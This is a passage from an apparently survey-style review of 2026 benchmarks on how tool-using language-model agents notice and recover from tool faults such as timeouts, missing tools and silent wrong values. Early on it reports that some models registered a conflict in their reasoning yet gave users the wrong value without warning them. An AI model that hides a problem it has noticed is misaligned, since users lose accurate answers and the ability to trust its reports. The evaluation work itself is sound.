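Six of the models adopted the wrong result in 40.2% of runs when it came from their own tool call, but in 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange ran, so the gap may have several causes. The gap still suggests that pasting an output into a prompt, as Sun and colleagues did, can make current models look more careful than they are as agents.

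Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In runs that ended with the wrong result, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. These models had usually noticed the problem but still gave the user the wrong answer. Across the interpreter and a web-search tool, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a wrong value warned the user about it.

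Small open models point out wrong outputs no more often. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters factual questions and tool outputs that contradicted the models' earlier answers. Two annotators read 120 responses to incorrect outputs and found none that acknowledged the contradiction.

### Explicit and silent faults in longer tasks

An agent working on a single sum has little else to attend to. Kraishan tested whether agents notice a fault in the middle of a longer task. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates services such as a file system, a share-trading account and a travel-booking site, and keeps track of what the agent has changed in them. In a typical task, the user makes five requests, one after another.

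The six models formed three pairs, each with one model that used extended reasoning and one that didn't: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted each task twice in each of five conditions, for 1,440 trials. To test a possible remedy, the Claude pair then repeated all its trials with an added prompt instruction to check after every call, which brought the total to 1,920.

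In one condition nothing went wrong. In the other four, a single fault occurred:

- **Timeout:** the call fails with a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** an error message reports that the tool is unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejects one of the agent's arguments as unknown.
- **Wrong value:** the call succeeds, but the output has a number shifted by 20% to 60%, a list with an item missing, or a replaced field.

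The wrong value appeared only in what the agent read, and the service itself stayed correct. Kraishan excluded the 226 trials in which the fault never fired because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

| Condition | Agent treated the output as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Identical call three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
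| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | – | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.8% | 0.6 |

Agents treated explicit faults as problems in 91.3% of trials. The rates for the three kinds of explicit fault differed by less than a percentage point, although each kind calls for a different response. The rate was 32.5 percentage points lower for the silent fault. Timing can't explain this gap, since timeouts and wrong values both typically occurred at the second step.

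The 26.8% comes from fault-free trials in which the call under examination had succeeded, and it makes the silent-fault figure less impressive than it looks. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of trials whatever the tool returned, the share of the remaining trials in which the fault itself made the difference is

$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 44\%$$

for wrong values, compared with about 88% for explicit faults. This is a rough correction, because some of those reports may have concerned real oddities in the services.

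No agent could have caught every wrong value, though, since a share price that is 30% too high may look normal. *SSCBench* (2026), a paper on how to interpret fault-injection tests, points out that an agent may see evidence against a wrong value only if it makes certain later calls. Kraishan didn't measure how many of the wrong values were detectable, so it's unclear how far 58.8% is below the achievable maximum.

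Varlamov and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between explicit and silent faults. After an error message, gemma-2-9b-it declined to answer 99.5% of the time. When the tool returned a plausible wrong answer to a question the model had just answered correctly, the model kept its own answer only 9.2% of the time. Handling error messages well is therefore weak evidence that an agent will catch wrong content.

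### Reasoning models noticed less and changed plan more

In Kraishan's 450 matched comparisons, reasoning models treated the faulty output as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their siblings, but they were 10.4 points more likely to replan. Replanning means that the first action after the fault used a different tool or different arguments from the failed call. The siblings recovered 2.4 points more often, a difference well within the margin of error.

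| Reasoning model minus sibling | Treated output as a problem | Changed next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 points | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |

Three pairs are too few to establish anything about reasoning models in general, and the Qwen3 pair accounts for much of the effect. It is the only pair with a reliable difference in replanning, and the Claude pair's difference in noticing disappears under another reasonable analysis. DeepSeek-R1 also had trouble with the interface and sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never ran.

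Kraishan's method can also undercount how often agents notice faults. A judge model used the tool call, its output and what the agent said next to decide whether the agent had treated the output as a problem. It agreed with Kraishan's own labels on 85.9% of 92 trials. But an agent that notices a fault without mentioning it counts as having missed it, which could particularly disadvantage reasoning models if they work out the discrepancy before they reply.

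Yang and colleagues' results make this more plausible. They measured how often the wrong value ended up in the final answer, and reasoning made this less common. With the faulty interpreter, the smaller Qwen3 model adopted the wrong result in 52.2% of runs without thinking and 39.4% with it. For the larger model, the rate fell from 37.9% to 19.2%. Reasoning may therefore help a model avoid using a wrong number even if it makes the model less likely to mention the error. But the two studies used different tasks, short sums and multi-step bookings, which could also explain their different results.

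### Reading the recovery figures

Kraishan counts a run as recovered if the services end in exactly the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. Using the model's own run as the reference avoids blaming the fault for tasks the model couldn't do anyway. But a fixed reference can cause another problem, which *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes for exact-match scoring of individual calls. An agent that receives a different value from the one in the reference run may be unable to produce the reference's later calls, in which case the scoring rule determines the recovery figure regardless of how the agent responds.

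The drawback of Kraishan's method is that the models' results vary even without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking to 41.7% for three of the other models. Runs recovered from a timeout 59.6% of the time, which should be compared with that 63.3% baseline rather than with 100%. The difference is under four points, which chance could easily explain.

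A noisy baseline can also hide real harm. If a fault ruined a tenth of the runs that would otherwise have matched, agreement would fall from 63.3% to about 57%, and an experiment with 24 tasks could easily miss that. The data rule out a very large effect of timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values on the end state, but not a moderate one.

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Kraishan attributes this to the fact that retrying cannot restore a lost tool. However, according to the experiment's description, calls after the fault behave normally, so it is unclear whether the tool remained unavailable or the agents believed the message that it was missing and stopped trying to use it.

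Wrong values barely changed the end state, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because Kraishan's recovery measure catches an error only when the agent acts on the wrong value. Suppose a user asks how much fuel is in the car, and the tool returns 14 gallons when the true figure is 10. The agent reports 14 and changes nothing, so the end state is correct even though the answer is wrong. If the user had instead asked the agent to fill the 20-gallon tank, the agent would have added 6 gallons when the tank needed 10, and the error would show up in the end state.

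A single fault seldom led to a long detour in these tasks and added between half a step and two steps on average. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, but nearly always with changed arguments, and identical repeats stayed below 2%. Kraishan didn't compute these rates for fault-free trials, and some runs of calls to one tool are ordinary work, such as creating three files. The limit of 15 tool calls per trial also prevents very long detours. Agents reached the limit in 23.2% of fault-free trials and in 24.8% to 31.7% of trials with a fault.

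### Does noticing lead to recovery?

In Kraishan's raw figures, agents recovered about as often when they treated the output as a problem (55.6% of trials) as when they did not (55.7%). But this comparison mixes different faults. Agents missed wrong values most often, and those were also among the faults that did least damage to the end state, which makes failing to notice look harmless.

When Kraishan compared trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high if the agent noticed the fault. For example, if 55% of agents that missed a fault recovered, about 65% of those that noticed it would. After Kraishan also adjusted for the model, the odds ratio fell to 1.29, or about 61% in the same example, and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the association therefore arises because some models are better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

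The fuel example illustrates why end states are a poor test of how much noticing a wrong value helps. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) scored the final answer instead. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 maths problems with tools, corrupting at most one tool output per run. Without a verification step, Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% and Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%.

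In two other conditions, the agents could call an optional verifier. The researchers counted any recomputation, cross-check or verifier call in these runs as a check. Agents reached the right answer in 76 of the 78 runs where they checked and in 12 of the 31 where they didn't.

This association is much stronger than Kraishan's, but agents may check mainly when the error is easy to see, and the problems were simple enough to solve by mental arithmetic. The tool also returned the right value on a second call, so even an identical retry would fix the error. Some agents recomputed the answer without mentioning the error, which is further evidence that agents notice more than they write.

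Gurram (2026) ran a larger paired experiment on the AgentProp-Bench benchmark in *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents*. The harness changed one argument in the agent's first tool call to a valid but wrong one, so the tool returned a correct result for the wrong query. For example, a weather query for London became one for Manchester. Seven models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, did the same tasks with and without the change, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs.

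The wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Many runs never had a working tool call to corrupt, but among the 376 pairs in which the altered run made at least one call and none failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In 286 pairs the agent was right without the change and wrong with it, and in 157 of these it never repeated the call with the correct argument. Agents rarely noticed the odd output and called the tool again.

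This differs from Kraishan's finding that wrong values hardly affected recovery, but the two studies measured different things. Gurram checked whether the agent's calls and answer matched the correct tool outputs, which catches errors that don't change a database, such as a wrong weather report. The scoring method also mattered. On the same 1,085 pairs, the increase was only 2.5 points when a panel of three judge models compared the answers with a written description of the task.

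Gurram's study also shows that a measure of noticing can easily mislead. Earlier versions reported that a model's ability to reject a bad argument was unrelated to its ability to recover from one. Gurram withdrew that claim after finding that the supposed rejections mostly reflected whether a model called a tool at all. Gemini-2.0-Flash was credited with rejecting 95% of the injected errors, but it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and often made up the result, so the injected error usually had nothing to affect.

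An agent that notices a fault still has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), models most often responded to a first failed call by retrying the same tool, doing so in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. Telling the models what the problem was improved their results, and the paper identifies diagnosis as the main bottleneck. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) instead suggests that agents need help choosing what to do next, since listing tools they could use to recover helped where adding detail about the fault did not. The two findings are compatible if an agent mainly needs to learn that retrying won't work and what else it could try.

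### The opposite error: ignoring a correct output

Agents also reject correct outputs, so making them more suspicious may not be enough. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, built around tool outputs that contradict what a model is likely to remember, such as a share price that differs from the familiar one. The benchmark treats the output as correct, so a model makes an error if it calls the tool but leaves the returned value out of its answer.

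Seventeen of the 19 models did this less than 6% of the time, and two Qwen models had the lowest rate, 0.67%. The rate was 11.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 30.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter automatic count that excluded the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. The rate may be higher in finance because models have strong associations with share prices and company valuations.

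Each of these tasks is a single question, so they don't show whether an agent would return to an ignored output later in a longer run. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) tested several tool-using models on maths problems and found that in at least 15% of wrong answers, the tool was right but the model stuck to its own reasoning. In these runs, the model often produced redundant reasoning or extra tool calls, like the agent in the primes example that wouldn't accept what it had already established.

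Soni's tasks can look exactly the same to an agent as the ones Yang and colleagues used, because in both a tool returns a value that conflicts with the model's memory. Keeping the remembered value is a failure in Soni's test, where the tool is right, but a success in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where it is wrong. A model that always accepts tool outputs would never ignore one in Soni's test, but it would adopt every wrong one in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Testing whether agents notice wrong outputs therefore requires both correct and incorrect outputs.

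Varlamov and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with both correct and wrong tool outputs, and the models mostly deferred to the tool in either case. When their own answer was wrong and the tool was correct, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When their own answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases.

An instruction to judge which source was more likely to be correct made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct keep 32 points more of its correct answers, but follow 9 points fewer of the correct tool outputs. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the tool is wrong. Consider only conflicts in which exactly one source is right, and let $q$ be the share in which it is the model. The instruction helps if

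$$32q > 9(1 - q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 22%. With a reliable tool and a small model, $q$ could well be lower than that, and the instruction would then cause more errors than it prevented. It also made the model 54 points less likely to decline to answer after an explicit tool error.

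## How much success is lost when tools fail: benchmark results

An agent can notice a fault and still fail its task, so researchers also run the same agents on the same tasks with and without faults and compare how many tasks they complete. In four benchmarks from 2026, the drop in completed tasks ranges from almost none to nearly all. The findings differ on which faults do the most damage, partly because the benchmarks differ in whether the agent can get around the fault and in what counts as success.

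### Five kinds of noise in everyday tasks

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to tasks from existing benchmarks and tested 24 models. In τ²-bench the agent serves airline and retail customers, and in VitaBench it handles jobs such as deliveries and in-store services. A third set consists of search questions that require facts from several articles.

Wang and colleagues took their types of noise from logs of real interactions between users and agents, then had a language model write the faulty outputs. They tuned that model's instructions to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, while keeping the task solvable, and then used the same instructions for every model. The results are therefore closer to a stress test than to an estimate of losses in ordinary use. The researchers also don't report having people solve the noisy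 tasks, so the only evidence that the tasks stayed solvable is their own procedure.

The main scores are averages over four attempts per task. Here are some of them, with noise in the tool outputs only:

| Model | τ²-bench, clean → noisy | VitaBench | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% → 61% | 53% → 45% | 49% → 37% |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% → 56% | 47% → 34% | 49% → 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 73% → 57% | 51% → 41% | 35% → 29% |
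| o3 | 70% → 57% | 50% → 46% | 46% → 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% → 30% | 41% → 31% | 29% → 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 47% → 31% | 25% → 17% | 21% → 22% |
| Average of all listed models | 64% → 42% | 41% → 32% | 36% → 29% |

On τ²-bench, o3 lost the smallest share of its successes, 19%, even though Wang and colleagues give it as their example of a reference agent. They also found that noise in the user's messages, such as contradictory instructions, lowered the average on τ²-bench to 57%, while tool noise lowered it to 42%. They suggest that a model can often infer what a confused user meant, but can't infer a fact that only the tool could supply.

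A breakdown by type of noise supports this. The examples below come from a lookup of a passenger's baggage allowance, and the scores are averages over the 16 model settings in the breakdown:

| Noise in the tool output | Example | Retail | In-store |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Economy, one bag | 72% | 55% |
| Execution failure | "Service unavailable", code 503 | 32% | 38% |
| Incomplete | The cabin class is missing | 39% | 29% |
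| Erroneous | First class, three bags | 48% | 51% |
| Misleading | A note that extra bags often travel free | 52% | 44% |
| Redundant | Added timestamps and debugging data | 65% | 55% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that execution failures reduce success the most. That holds in 15 of the 16 retail settings, but incomplete outputs were the most harmful type in 12 of the 16 in-store settings. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 59% to 41% with execution failures and to 13% with incomplete outputs. In both cases the agent lacks information it needs, which seems to matter more than whether it gets an error message.

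Small differences in the breakdown mean little because it has some oddities. Three models have identical scores on one set of search questions, and redundant output leaves every in-store score unchanged. The delivery scores without noise also differ between two tables.

### Timing, uncertainty and reasoning

Noise in the middle of a run usually did more harm than noise near the start or end. The researchers chose when to inject the noise, so this result is not just a correlation. They suggest that agents are cautious at first, commit to decisions in the middle based on what they have gathered, and have few choices left at the end, but they didn't test this explanation. Timing also determines which outputs the noise affects, and the middle of a customer-service run may contain the lookups that everything else depends on.

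Wang and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were at each step, in 50 sampled runs across six scenarios. Their measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The usual formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 95% chance of one and a 5% chance of the other gives about 0.29 bits. Without noise, entropy fell as the agent worked towards a solution. With tool noise, it stayed relatively high from the middle of the run to the end.

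The researchers describe this as a correlation between noise and instability. The noise may well have caused the uncertainty, since they chose which runs received noise, but nothing shows that the uncertainty caused the failures. An agent that never receives a customer's order details has good reason to be uncertain, and it would fail even if it were confident.

The evidence on reasoning models is weaker still. Wang and colleagues report that models with extended thinking were less robust than others in most scenarios. Reading the runs, they found that these models often treated noise as a meaningful clue and built an argument around it, but they don't report how often. They attribute the behavior to training on carefully cleaned data, but they didn't test this explanation by training a model on noisy data.

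The main results for tool noise don't consistently show a disadvantage for thinking models. Of the seven models tested on τ²-bench both with and without thinking, five lost a smaller share of their successes with thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22% with thinking and 32% without. On the search questions, the thinking models as a group lost more, 22% compared with 18%. Reasoning models may sometimes explain noise away, but these figures don't show that reasoning makes agents less robust overall.

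### Retrying, rerouting and stopping

Wang and colleagues don't say whether a retry would have cleared their execution failures, so it is hard to tell what a good agent could have done. Zhu and colleagues designed ToolMaze to make this explicit. Each of its 400 basic tasks is a graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose edges show which calls need the output of others. The researchers built each graph first and then had a language model turn it into a user's request, so they can list every valid way to complete the task.

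There are 100 tasks at each of four levels:

1. A chain of calls with no alternative tools.
2. A chain in which one step has a direct substitute, either a single tool or a short series of tools.
3. A chain in which one step has a substitute route, and both routes consist of several tools.
4. A longer task with several such choices.

Every task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four fault types, which gives 2,000 test cases. The tools are simulated, and an agent gets at most 25 steps. If a step has alternatives, the fault affects the one the agent tries first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. Transient faults last one call.

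The model that wrote the silent faults had to produce errors that an agent could detect with common sense, such as a stock of −5 items or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. It also had to change the fields that later steps use, so an agent that ignores the fault will usually fail the task.

These are the success rates under the standard prompt, which does not mention that tools can fail:

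| Model | No fault | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
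| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 42.5% | 15.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5% | 40.5% | 16.5% | 6.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 completed 70% of tasks when there were no faults and an average of 31% across the four fault types, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate without faults, but it dropped 28 points under a fault that a single retry would have cleared. The Qwen models lost almost nothing to the same fault. A model's success rate without faults is evidently a poor guide to how well it handles even the easiest type of fault.

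Whether a silent fault was transient or permanent made hardly any difference. This makes sense if the agents mostly didn't react to silent faults. For example, an agent that accepts the weather in Tokyo as the weather in Beijing doesn't call the tool again, so it never finds out whether the fault has gone away.

### Measuring recovery and its cost

A model that often fails without faults will also often fail with them, so Zhu and colleagues calculate a recovery rate from only those runs that met the fault:

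$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs that met the fault and recovered}}{\text{runs that met the fault}}$$

An agent recovers from a fault by retrying successfully, taking another valid route, or stopping if none exists. It can still fail the task later.

Zhu and colleagues also average the recovery cost, $1 - c^*/c$, over a set of runs. Suppose a booking tool fails once and the shortest way to finish takes four more calls, including the retry ($c^* = 4$). If an agent takes six calls ($c = 6$), its recovery cost is $1 - 4/6 \approx 0.33$. A failed run counts as 1, and a run in which the agent never encounters the fault counts as 0. The average over one run of each kind would be about 0.44.

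That last rule can make a weak model look efficient. On level 2 tasks with silent transient faults, the average cost was 53% for Qwen3.5-397B and 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though their success rates were almost the same, at 8% and 9%. Their recovery rates, 11.48% and 7.45%, correspond to 7 recoveries in 61 runs for Qwen and 7 in 94 for Claude. Qwen's average cost was lower mostly because 39 of its 100 runs never reached the fault. Averaging cost only over the runs that reached the fault would better measure wasted effort.

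### When the correct response is to stop

The value of another route shows up clearly when the results are split by level. These are average success rates for the six open models and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Level | No fault | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No alternative | 73% | 53% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 2. Direct substitute | 59% | 53% | 51% | 15% | 14% |
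| 3. Substitute route of several tools | 59% | 54% | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| 4. Several choices | 41% | 33% | 19% | 5% | 6% |

When a tool had an explicit permanent fault but another tool could directly replace it, the models completed nearly as many tasks as after a transient fault. When replacing it required a sequence of several tools, success fell by more than half. When there was no alternative, success was close to zero.

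The near-zero figure should be interpreted carefully because a level 1 task cannot be completed after a permanent fault. The agent succeeds only if it stops and makes no further calls that depend on the broken step. Zhu and colleagues describe a failed run in which a date-conversion tool failed permanently and the agent kept calling the tools that came after it.

Requiring agents to stop makes sense when the next step is to email a customer the converted date, since stopping is clearly better than sending a made-up one. But the instructions in the standard prompt were to complete all sub-tasks and not skip any, with no mention of stopping, so an agent that carried on was partly following them. The pass rates of 1% to 9% across all nine models therefore reflect how agents resolved this conflict as well as how well they handle a dead end. Some users would also prefer an agent that finished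 whatever it could and reported the rest.

However, the stopping rule doesn't explain why silent faults look so harmful. Without the level 1 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score 74% with no fault, 53% with explicit transient faults, 34% with explicit permanent faults, 8% with silent transient faults, and 7% with silent permanent faults. The explicit permanent score rises by seven points, but the gap between explicit and silent faults remains.

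*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept at least one working route in every task and told agents that each task was solvable, so stopping was always wrong. Even so, when tools were blocked, GPT-5.4 ended 81% of its failed runs (excluding formatting failures) by declaring that it couldn't find or verify the answer. The same tendency to give up would have helped it on a level 1 ToolMaze task with a permanent fault. A high stopping rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent can tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones unless the test includes both.

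### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the six open models' success without faults and their recovery rate, each against the logarithm of the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.85 more points of success but only 4.88 more points of recovery. Their claim that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with size comes from dividing the first figure by the second.

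Six data points are very few for comparing two slopes, and the models come from four developers with different training methods. The line for success predicts a gain of about 19 points from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-397B, but the actual gain was half a point. Their average recovery rates were also nearly equal, at about 29.5%. Most of the slope for success must come from differences between developers, in particular the high scores of GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Parameter count is also an awkward measure here, since the two Qwen3.5 models use only about 3 and 17 billion of their parameters for each token.

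The ratio of 3.66 also depends on measuring improvement in percentage points. Under the standard prompt, the six models averaged about 55% success without faults and 30% recovery. Relative to those averages, a tenfold increase in size raises fault-free success by roughly a third and recovery by roughly a sixth, so recovery improves about half as fast. The data suggest that a model can get much better at ordinary tasks without getting much better at recovery, but 3.66 is far too precise.

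### What happens to a wrong value

ToolMaze shows that silent faults ruin most runs, but the success rates don't show how. Liu and colleagues traced the wrong values through the rest of the run. PlanBench-XL has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, too many to describe to the agent at once. Within 100 turns, the agent must search for tools by describing the information it has or wants, then chain at least five calls to reach the answer.

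To inject a fault, the researchers block a tool that lies on a valid route. When the agent's search would have found it, the search returns a replacement. If the blocked tool looks up the status of a refund, for example, its replacement might do one of the following:

- return an error message that the service is unavailable;
- return a nonsensical refund status, "tuna";
- look up the status of the order instead.

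The researchers check that at least one route remains open, and they block the same tools for every model.

The tasks are hard even without blocking. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%, while five of the ten models solved less than 4%. Liu and colleagues then studied four models under blocking. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when only one route was left open, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. This fits the pattern in ToolMaze, where models did much better with a direct substitute than with a longer workaround.

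Silent faults led to the lowest accuracy in all four models when the same tools were blocked and only the behaviour of the replacements changed. This is among the best evidence that whether a fault is visible itself matters, because the other routes were the same in each condition.

In runs that mixed all three kinds of faulty replacement, agents passed the returned value on to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases after a silent fault and 0% after an explicit one. The rate after silent faults was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B.

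The zero is less impressive than it seems, because an error message contains no value that an agent could pass on. Some agents still went on to search for tools that would use the output they had never received. By contrast, at most 3% of the faulty replacements that agents called were tools with a different function, so models seem to read a tool's description more critically than its output.

Further exploration recovered little of the lost success. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times per run, but most models improved by less than five points. A real user usually couldn't give this help, because they wouldn't know that the answer was wrong.

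Agents also made many unhelpful calls when they had a better option. In failed runs with blocking, they had already found a tool that would have brought them closer to the answer in 71.1% of these cases. The figure was 78.0% without blocking, so the difficulty of recovering from an unhelpful call isn't specific to tool faults. The models failed in different ways. Under blocking, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching until the run ended in 85% of its failures, while Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value as its answer in 72% of its failures.

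### Damaged outputs in a single call

Long tasks make it hard to tell whether an agent misread an output or made a mistake later. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting each test to one tool call. The model picks a tool, fills in the arguments, reads what comes back and gives a final result. The benchmark uses 16 simulated tools and disturbs either the tool descriptions, the user's request, the content of the output or the execution itself, at three levels of severity.

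Seven models averaged 97.9% without any disturbance. The average was 91.8% with altered tool descriptions, 77.3% with altered requests, 68.8% with execution faults and 45.5% with damaged outputs. Damaged outputs were the hardest category for every model:

| Model | No disturbance | Execution fault | Damaged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 74.5% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 74.8% | 51.2% |
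| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 70.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 63.7% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4% | 64.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 100% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.7% | 61.6% | 31.9% |

The damaged outputs were of four types: missing fields, unfamiliar structure, wrong values, and misleading extra candidates. The models did worst when fields were missing, scoring 14.2%, and scored 46.0% when the structure was unfamiliar. They scored about 61% on the other two types, a figure calculated from the overall average. Missing information was therefore a bigger problem than false information, as in the in-store tasks of Wang and colleagues.

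But some of the missing information may have been impossible to recover. Only one of the 48 most severe cases was solved by any model, and a person who reviewed 20 outputs of this severity judged the answer at least partly recoverable in 7. For the mildest cases, the answer was judged at least partly recoverable in all 20 outputs reviewed, but at least one model found it in only 23 of 48. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the task exposes a real gap between models and people. That is convincing for mild damage, but many of the failures under severe damage are probably weak evidence about the models' abilities.

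For the execution faults, a model had to give the right final result and also state whether the call had succeeded, whether a retry made sense and what kind of failure had occurred. Models judged correctly whether to retry in 94.9% of cases, but gave the right final result in only 73.8%. They didn't have to carry out the retry, so the score measures diagnosis more than recovery.

A smaller test combined two disturbances, such as a contradictory request and an output with competing answers. At the highest severity, average success was 20.0%, compared with 29.2% under the harder of the two disturbances alone. Tests of single disturbances may therefore understate the loss when several occur at once.

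### Which faults do the most damage?

These results seem to clash with one another and with Kraishan's, in which only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

| Study | Way around the fault | What counts as success | Most damaging fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Some way remains, but not necessarily a retry | Completing the task | Execution failure in most task sets |
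| Zhu and colleagues | A retry, another route or stopping | Completing a valid route or stopping correctly | Silent faults |
| Liu and colleagues | At least one other route | A correct answer based on valid outputs | Silent faults |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reading the damaged output correctly | A correct result, plus a diagnosis for execution faults | Missing fields |
| Kraishan | Later calls work normally | The same end state as a fault-free run | Message that a tool is missing |

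Alternative routes explain part of the disagreement. In ToolMaze's level 1 tasks, which have no alternative route, agents succeeded 4% of the time with an explicit permanent fault and 1% with a silent one. When a direct substitute was available, the rates were 51% and 14%. So silent faults are much worse than explicit permanent ones only when the agent has something else to try.

Routes don't explain the whole difference. One retry fixes a transient fault at level 1 whether the fault is explicit or silent, and the stopping rule doesn't apply. Yet the models completed 53% of the tasks with explicit faults and 2% of those with silent ones. The obvious difference is that an error message prompts the agent to act.

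Solvability probably matters most for Wang and colleagues' results. Their execution failures lowered the retail average from 72% to 32%. In ToolMaze, explicit transient faults lowered the average of the eight models in the first table only from 60% to 50%, while permanent ones lowered it to 25%. The retail result looks more like the permanent case. Perhaps a retry often didn't help, or the failures hit several calls in the same run. Wang and colleagues don't report either, so we can't settle this part of the disagreement from their results.

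Most of the difference between ToolMaze and Kraishan's experiment comes from how they define success. Zhu and colleagues deliberately corrupted values that later steps needed, so an agent that accepted them would normally fail, whereas Kraishan's wrong values often left the end state unchanged. Erroneous outputs had just as little effect in the airline tasks of Wang and colleagues, where GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 79.2% to 78.7%.

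A simple formula shows how all of these rankings can be right. Let $u$ be the chance that the faulty output affects what the test scores, $n$ the chance that the agent notices the fault, and $r$ the chance that an agent that notices it finds a way around it. The share of otherwise successful runs that the fault ruins is then

$$L = u(1 - nr)$$

With some invented but plausible numbers:

| Fault | $u$ | $n$ | $r$ | Runs ruined |
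|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout that a retry clears | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Tool removed, no substitute | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| Wrong value that a later step needs | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 91% |
| Wrong value that rarely affects the score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |

The second and third rows resemble the worst cases in ToolMaze, and the first and fourth resemble the faults that did little harm in Kraishan's experiment. The formula leaves out false alarms and wasted steps, but it shows why a ranking of faults from one benchmark may not hold on another. An error message raises $n$ but not $r$, and a spare tool helps only agents that have noticed they need it.

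These benchmarks don't measure how often each fault occurs, which also matters. Suppose that 10% of an agent's runs contained an explicit transient fault and 1% a silent one. Based on Claude Sonnet 4.6's ToolMaze results, the explicit faults would lower overall success by 2.8 points and the silent ones by 0.7. The explicit faults, though individually milder, would reduce success four times as much, so teaching the agent to retry would be the more useful fix.

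## Wrong and misleading search results

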